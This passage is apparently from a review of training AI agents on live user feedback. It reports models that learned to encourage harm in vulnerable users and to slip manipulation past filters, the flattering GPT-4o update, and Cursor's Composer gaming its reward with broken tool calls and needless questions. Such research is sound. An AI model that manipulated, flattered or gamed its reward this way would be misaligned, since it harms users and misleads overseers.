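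At first, all the simulated users rewarded harm. This is plausible when a booking fails, because customers can't see the error, but many people struggling with drugs would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the drug-and-temptation setting with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions that made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% properly. This happened even when the descriptions didn't show that the vulnerable users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

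The good feedback from the 98% didn't prevent this because the best policy depends on x, which includes what users reveal about themselves. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users approve of encouragement and 50% approve of honest advice, compared with 10% and 70% of everyone else. If the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, average approval would be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 for encouragement and 0.696 for honest advice, so encouragement would practically disappear. If the model can tell them apart, the majority's feedback doesn't affect the best policy for vulnerable users. With β at 0.05, encouragement then rises from 1% to about 97% of answers to vulnerable users and vanishes for everyone else.

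A real network uses the same weights for all its users, so good habits learned from the majority might have carried over to the minority. The experiment showed that they did not carry over enough.

This makes live feedback riskier than judgements from paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user who gives live feedback has just told the model about themselves in conversation. An agent needs the same kind of information to learn one family's names for its mugs, so developers can't simply withhold it.

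### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour. The safety examples improved its scores on standard tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

Tests of sycophancy and toxic language were poor at detecting manipulation. Models that had learned to manipulate users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores didn't change at all, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble what those users said.

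The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was consistently the best. In the booking setting, one filtered model was in a way worse than a model trained without a filter. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked, which customers would soon have discovered, and instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let these conversations through because such doubts look ordinary. In the temptation and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

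When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified encouraging a vulnerable user as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence of a deliberate plan. But it suggests that developers can't rely on such reasoning to expose the problem.

### How realistic the simulation was

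One objection is that no real person gave this feedback. The researchers decided that some users would reward harm, and the model then learned to harm them. They concede that the setting in which users tried something harmful was unrealistic, but reply that testing on real people would be costly and perhaps unethical, and that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

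The reply is sound about the mechanism, because the experiment shows what training does with such feedback, but the experiment can't show how many people give it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search real users' conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In some, Claude told people that their suspicions of an elaborate conspiracy were right. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word, and some users later regretted sending them.

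The most common severe problem in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 was a distorted view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

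So some real users reward answers that may harm them. The data don't show that Claude learned the behaviour from those ratings, and most of the conversations had only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may genuinely want to defer to an assistant. But this is the pattern Williams and colleagues assumed, in a minority about as large as they had in mind, or smaller.

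### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users. It had finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

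OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

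Adding a useful reward could make a flattering answer score higher overall than a frank one. Suppose the main reward scores the flattering answer 0.1 lower, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 0.2 higher. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the flattering answer still scores 0.025 lower overall. If they make up half, it scores 0.05 higher, and training will make such answers more likely. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so these numbers only illustrate its explanation.

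Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call". Testing whether users like a model can't show whether training has made it sycophantic. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and may block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials and automatic tests look good.

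### Where sycophancy comes from

The GPT-4o case fits a common explanation of sycophancy, that people prefer agreement and models learn to agree from those preferences. Three papers from 2026 reached different conclusions about how much this explains.

Shapira and colleagues come closest to supporting it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistake, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they collected 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that accepted the mistake scored higher on average.

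They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This confirms the theory, but it also means that the reward discouraged sycophancy on most of these questions.

They also suspect that feedback is more biased when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to give a lower rating to an answer that corrects it. This would apply to most live feedback from users, but the paper does not test it.

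In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) investigated when sycophancy appears during training. They studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. All three had first learned to predict text, then imitated example answers, and then trained on preferences. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had also trained on tasks that a program could check. The table gives each version's sycophancy score, as a percentage, on three tests: whether users can talk it out of a correct answer, whether it shares their opinions, and whether it flatters them when giving advice.

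| Test | Model | Text prediction | Imitation | Preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing users' opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
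| Flattering users who want advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and the average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. The models had picked up most of their flattery by the end of the imitation stage. OLMo 3's largest increase in sharing opinions came after the preference stage, during training on checkable tasks.

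Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training examples activated a pattern inside each network that is associated with sycophantic answers. Examples from the imitation and preference stages activated it to a similar degree, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples. Even so, the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three cases, so the preferences leaned towards sycophancy.

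This argument has an important gap. Many of the example answers came from stronger models that had themselves been trained on preferences. The small models may therefore have picked up a habit that the stronger models learned from human approval. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly each answer supported the user's claim, and separately whether the claim deserved support. In two large collections of human judgements, people preferred the more supportive answer more often than the less supportive one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In a third collection, with raters from five countries, the difference was only 1.5 points. In all three, the two answers most often tied on how supportive they were.

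Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, which is not sycophancy, but the collections differed widely on wrong claims. When the claim was a mistaken moral judgement, for example about a quarrel, the difference in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, was 23.4 points in favour of supportive answers. In the five-country collection, it was 2.3 points against them. Who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge may therefore matter as much as the fact that it comes from people.

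The same researchers found that training can encourage flattery even without human approval. When a language model does the grading, its instructions can accidentally favour agreement. The researchers asked Claude to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some of the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A small model trained on criteria emphasising these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on criteria emphasising the opposite. The researchers had picked the values most likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values showed no consistent pattern.

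Information about the user had a larger effect. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The users were invented, so real profiles might have a larger or smaller effect, but an agent that remembers a person's habits and expressions will have this kind of information in its context.

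All three papers find that human preferences favour agreement in some cases and disfavour it in others. They differ mainly on where sycophancy starts. Shapira and colleagues infer that the bias must lie in the reward, because optimisation can amplify a bias but can't create one. Yang and colleagues find that most of the behaviour is present before any such reward is used. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Shapira and colleagues' theory explains how far training moves a model from its starting policy, while most of Yang and colleagues' findings concern the starting policy itself. In the example of the quarrel, Shapira and colleagues' theory explains the rise from 20% to 65%, and Yang and colleagues' work addresses where the initial 20% came from.

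For live feedback, the rise matters more. The models that Yang and colleagues studied had learned from fixed sets of preferences, many of which probably favoured correcting the user. Their small average change in sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about an agent that keeps training on the approval of the people it talks to, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. But it does mean that removing human approval from training would not remove sycophancy.

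### Rewarding benefit instead of approval

The smallest remedy would keep approval as the reward but subtract a penalty whenever the model agrees with something false. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. If the user in the quarrel was in the wrong, this penalty is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the agreeable answer stays at 20%, so any earlier sycophancy remains. The method also needs a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and a model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

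Liang and colleagues delayed the judgement. In their method, a language model plays the customer, decides what to buy based on the chatbot's advice, and judges the chatbot only after learning how the purchase turned out. The outcomes are simulated and may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve them by exaggerating, because claiming that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change its actual resolution.

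In the experiment with 200 people, the chatbot trained this way scored 3.69 just after the decision, and the one trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74. After the outcome, the first still scored 3.71, while the second had fallen to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 23% for the first and 64% for the second. A trial that collected only customers' first impressions, like the one OpenAI ran, would have shown little difference between the two chatbots.

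Shopping is an easy case because a list of features settles whether the customer got what they needed, but no such list exists for a quarrel with a friend. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss these harder cases and propose that AI companies offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest really likes them. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but after several weeks it may have kept the person from facing the truth, and no single rating would show this.

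They suggest three kinds of reward. The easiest to implement would score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's point of view. The second would use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest to implement would compare whole series of conversations by their results, which researchers could learn by asking volunteers about regret or progress days or weeks later. This last kind is closest to what matters, but it makes credit assignment very difficult. If someone is happier after a month, the reason may be friends, sleep or work, with little contribution from the agent.

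Training a model for well-being also raises objections of principle. Following people up for weeks requires sensitive information about their lives, and the company has to decide what well-being is. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode themselves, see why the model disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it. That makes the mode less paternalistic, but people who most enjoy agreement may be the least likely to switch it on.

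OpenAI announced a less ambitious change after the GPT-4o update, saying it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. How well this works will depend on how satisfaction is measured. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the flattering model, so a company that counted repeat visits as a sign of satisfaction would reward flattery again.

Rewarding agents for later results could even make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues expect an agent that optimises over longer periods to become better at influencing people, although their attempts to optimise over up to ten steps were too unstable to test this. If the reward is a person's lack of regret after a month, the agent can earn it by giving good advice or by spending the month persuading the person that the advice was good. Liang and colleagues' method avoids this problem in shopping because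 the agent's words can't change the product. But an agent that talks to someone every day can influence how much regret or satisfaction they feel.

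## Gamed measurements, hostile feedback and language that drifts

Even if users approved only of answers that were good for them, training on their reactions could go wrong. A program has to record each reaction and turn it into a number, and an agent can learn to exploit gaps in that process. Some users also mislead the agent on purpose. And an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may gradually stop using words as people do.

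### Gaps in the record

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people who use it in their work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer and converts their reactions into rewards. These rewards are noisy, and each update needs a lot of data. Cursor then calculates new weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the same version that is being updated. Jackson and colleagues say that training on reactions to older versions would make it easier to push a habit past the point where it helps.

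Jackson and colleagues compared a newly trained version of Composer with the old one by giving each to different users. With the new version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages were 3.13% less common, and response times were 10.3% shorter. They don't give the number of users or a margin of error. Composer is also trained on reactions like these, so the first two figures might have improved even if it had only learned to exploit how Cursor records them.

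Composer did learn to do that at least twice. To work on code, it calls tools that read files or run commands. Cursor threw away any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail the task. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, a task that Composer completes 20% of the time brings an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a discarded example brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which made attempting the task the better choice again.

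Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could put off a risky edit by asking the user for clarification. Clarifying questions are often useful, and Cook and colleagues had to train their models to ask more of them. But Cursor's reward function never made editing more attractive than asking another question, so without a correction Composer would have edited code less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

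### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to get away with in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that "if our reward truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. That is true, but both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

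There is some support for preferring real users. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there that it doesn't use with customers. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) calls users the most faithful judges of whether an agent has done what they wanted.

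However, Cursor found the needless questions through monitoring, and developers can monitor simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that a later version had to rebuild features removed from programs. In one case it found details of a deleted function in a leftover file, and in another it reconstructed code from a compiled program. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both. The Qwen Team combined monitoring with a filter for badly specified tasks. On three sets of programming problems, the share its model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

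Real users will notice when an agent asks a pointless question, but they may keep an edit with a security flaw and so reward the agent for it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, before many bugs appear. Cursor expects slower but clearer feedback as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result.

Cursor is describing its own product, and Jackson and colleagues don't compare how long cheating went unnoticed in simulations and in real use. Their argument is convincing for faults that disrupt a user's work, but much less convincing for hidden ones.

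### Users who give feedback in bad faith

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that an ordinary user's votes could plant false claims in a language model trained on those votes. Developers who train models on public feedback therefore need to limit the harm that any one user can do.

One defence is to look for users whose feedback is often wrong. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using simulated users who each labelled about ten sentences as safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on honest labels had an error rate of 4%, which rose to 31% when half the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

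Their best defence against these trolls compared each label with the prediction of a model trained on the rest of the data. It removed every label from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, and only the suspicious labels from everyone else. This cut the error rate to 12%. Checking each label without considering who gave it cut the rate only to 19%, because a single odd label may be an honest mistake, while seven out of ten from the same user probably aren't.

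The defence raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when everyone was honest. It also raised the rate from 21% to 28% when trolls submitted only subtle abuse and always labelled it safe, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse.

Half is a high proportion of trolls. Paid raters reviewed a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had released to the public. They judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all people's messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Someone who is rude to a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly.

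Developers can also limit each person's influence without deciding whom to trust. Suppose four people rate an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of ten, and a fifth gives it 0 out of spite. The mean falls from 7 to 5.6, but the median stays at 7. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), a study of networks whose members score one another's work, found that medians resisted manipulation from the start. Weighting members by past reliability worked only if the weights separated reliable members from unreliable ones. Sometimes they didn't, because the system judged reliability by agreement with a consensus that the unreliable members had helped to form.

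Some people exaggerate to get their way without being hostile, like a diner who likes mild food and calls every spicy dish inedible. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such person can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. However, with *k* people, the worst-case result of any strategyproof method is at most 1/*k* as good for the group as the best possible policy. The proof relies on a voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

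Their compromise is to estimate what each person values and take the median across people for each feature of an answer. People can still gain a little by exaggerating. Under some further assumptions, the limit on this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of judgements each person gives, so four times as many judgements halve the limit.

These defences have a particular drawback when an agent is learning conventions, because they give little weight to people who disagree with the majority. If teenagers start using an insult as a compliment, a filter trained on everyone else's labels will treat them like trolls. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) reports such a false alarm in a system where several participants jointly trained a model. One existing defence suppressed both malicious participants but also reduced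 an honest participant's influence to about zero in most rounds.

Developers could avoid part of this problem by keeping each user's private conventions in that user's own memory store and applying the strict defences only to feedback that changes the shared weights. A hostile user could then teach their own agent nonsense without affecting anyone else's.

### Rewards that change the language

Accurate feedback on whether a task succeeded can still lead an agent away from ordinary language. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each player had a private value for every item, and its reward was the total value of the items it got. The networks first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other. When both networks learned during practice, their messages moved away from human language.

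The researchers therefore froze one negotiator and trained only the other, with one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained negotiator still drifted slightly. Its *perplexity* on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely words it chose between at each step, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that a different bargaining strategy may explain part of the rise.

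After practice, the negotiator's average score against the frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, it fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the practiced negotiator reached a deal in only 67.3% of games, compared with 76.5% for the one trained only by imitation.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared several ways of training a speaker for a reference game with two cartoon scenes. The table shows how often listeners picked the right scene when the two were similar. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

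| How the speaker learned | Network trained as its listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Imitating human captions | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the starting policy | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward used only to choose between captions | 83% | 86% |

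The speaker that learned from reward alone developed a code that worked almost perfectly with its listener but that no person could understand. A speaker that started with English captions and then trained on reward without a penalty began to produce ungrammatical messages, one of which mostly repeated the word "camping". Other speakers kept their grammar but changed what words meant, using "tree" for the ground.

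Language can also drift while every sentence remains correct English. In one test, the speaker had to choose from captions that people had written, and it chose "Mike has a hat". This was true of both scenes, so a human listener could only guess which was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The two networks had evidently come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the scenes. Lazaridou and colleagues call this a conceptual pact, like those between human partners, but the people the networks were meant to talk to had no part in it.

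The problem can also occur in newer language models. Developers now train these on problems with checkable answers, and often reward only the final answer, not the reasoning the model writes before it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that such a reward sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas imitating a fixed set of examples does. They also trained three small models on school maths and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three, guessing was harder after reinforcement learning than after imitation. The third could already solve many of the problems and hardly drifted. Drift may therefore be most likely when a model has to find new ways of solving problems.

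### How to hold language in place

Continued imitation gives the agent ongoing practice in how people talk, and a penalty for leaving the starting policy discourages unusual wording. Both helped in Lazaridou and colleagues' study, but the speakers trained in these ways still did worse with people than the one that had only imitated captions. The best speaker used a frozen captioning network to produce 20 captions, and a separate part of the speaker learned from the reward which one to use. This protects the language well, but it limits the speaker to captions that the frozen network can produce.

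Practising with a partner that doesn't change also helps, because the partner can't adopt a private code. When Lazaridou and colleagues used a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed, the speaker with the penalty succeeded with people 75% of the time, up from 69%.

Other remedies try to preserve meaning as well as fluency. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that rewarding messages for being probable English reduced drift, but did not preserve their meaning and encouraged the overuse of common grammatical words. Also tying the messages to pictures worked better. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy. This reduced drift and improved success at the task without outside rules about grammar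 or meaning.

All methods that hold an agent to existing usage make it harder to invent a new convention. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of calling a chipped mug "Tuesday", and the name would earn 1 point more than any alternative. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies that chance by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, which raises it to only about 2%. But if someone in the family has just introduced the name, the starting policy takes the conversation into account and may already use it half the time. The penalty then hardly matters, so it mainly discourages an agent from proposing new names, not from adopting other people's.

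The penalty also need not prevent agents from starting familiar kinds of conventions. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker learned to shorten its descriptions while interacting with people. Sullivan and Koller point out that the speaker's training method could not have caused unlimited drift.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This is less serious than it sounds because they measure drift by comparing the probabilities of whole responses, including the final answers. A model that becomes certain of the right answer therefore counts as drifting even if its wording is ordinary. They accept this, but argue that if familiar reasoning starts leading to different answers, its meaning must have changed. The theorem doesn't show how much a given cap lowers the highest reward, and they didn't test this in their experiments.

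### A collapse and a repair in music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) measured both the damage from a narrow reward and the effect of a remedy. Its agent had to play chords along with a melody without knowing which notes would come next. The agent first imitated existing songs, then practised for a reward that measured how well its chords fitted the melody. This reward came mainly from networks trained on real songs, not from listeners' approval. The agent learned to repeat a few safe chords.

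To prevent this, the researchers added a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell human chord sequences from the agent's. If the discriminator gives a sequence a probability D of being human, the agent receives an extra reward of −ln(1 − D), which is about 0.1 when D is 0.1 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. Endless repetition earns little of this extra reward because it is easy to recognise, and varied chords that ignore the melody lose the main reward. DeepMind's first Playhouse agents had a similar reward for behaving like people.

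A discriminator that learns too fast recognises everything the agent plays as the agent's, so the agent can't earn more reward by changing how it plays. After a short initial phase, the researchers therefore updated the discriminator only when the agent had recently been doing well against it.

In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the agent's playing.

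| Version | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored about two thirds of the lost diversity and slightly improved harmony. Both versions with reinforcement learning already had a penalty for straying from a model trained on real songs, so the penalty alone had not prevented the collapse. But its weight was only 0.001, and a larger weight might have worked better. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 without increasing diversity.

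Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the one with the discriminator the highest average ratings, and rated it significantly higher than an older system trained by reinforcement learning for adapting quickly and letting them feel in control. One musician complained that the older system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But the older system had also learned from fewer songs, and no musician played with a version that lacked only the discriminator, so the simulations are better evidence that the discriminator caused the improvement.

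For conventions, a discriminator has much the same drawback as imitation. It rewards sequences that resemble existing songs, so it would probably penalize two players for developing a style of their own.

### Whether people change their language too

People can also adapt to the agent, as CerealBar's players did. Lazaridou and colleagues expected something similar, so they mixed messages from different speakers to keep their human listeners from getting used to one speaker's habits.

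People don't always adapt as much as simulated partners do. The accompanist that had only imitated songs reached a harmony of 0.650 with a simulated melody player trained to fit in with its partner, but only 0.448 with musicians. The comparison is rough, because the musicians also had to change key and played for a minute or two at a time.

Some users make the agent adapt instead. Sullivan and Koller describe online tools that translate "Claudish", the peculiar style of Anthropic's Claude models, into plain English. One tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". Other users instruct their agents to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of the language. These anecdotes don't show how many people pick up the agent's expressions.

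All this evidence is about how people behave while using an agent. To find out whether agents are changing language more widely, researchers would have to study how the same people talk to each other afterwards.

Users can also hide drift by adapting to it. If regular users learn what an agent means by an odd expression, they stop objecting to it and begin to reward it in their feedback. The expression may be a good convention between one person and their agent, but it becomes a problem when training puts it into weights that also serve new users, who never agreed to it.
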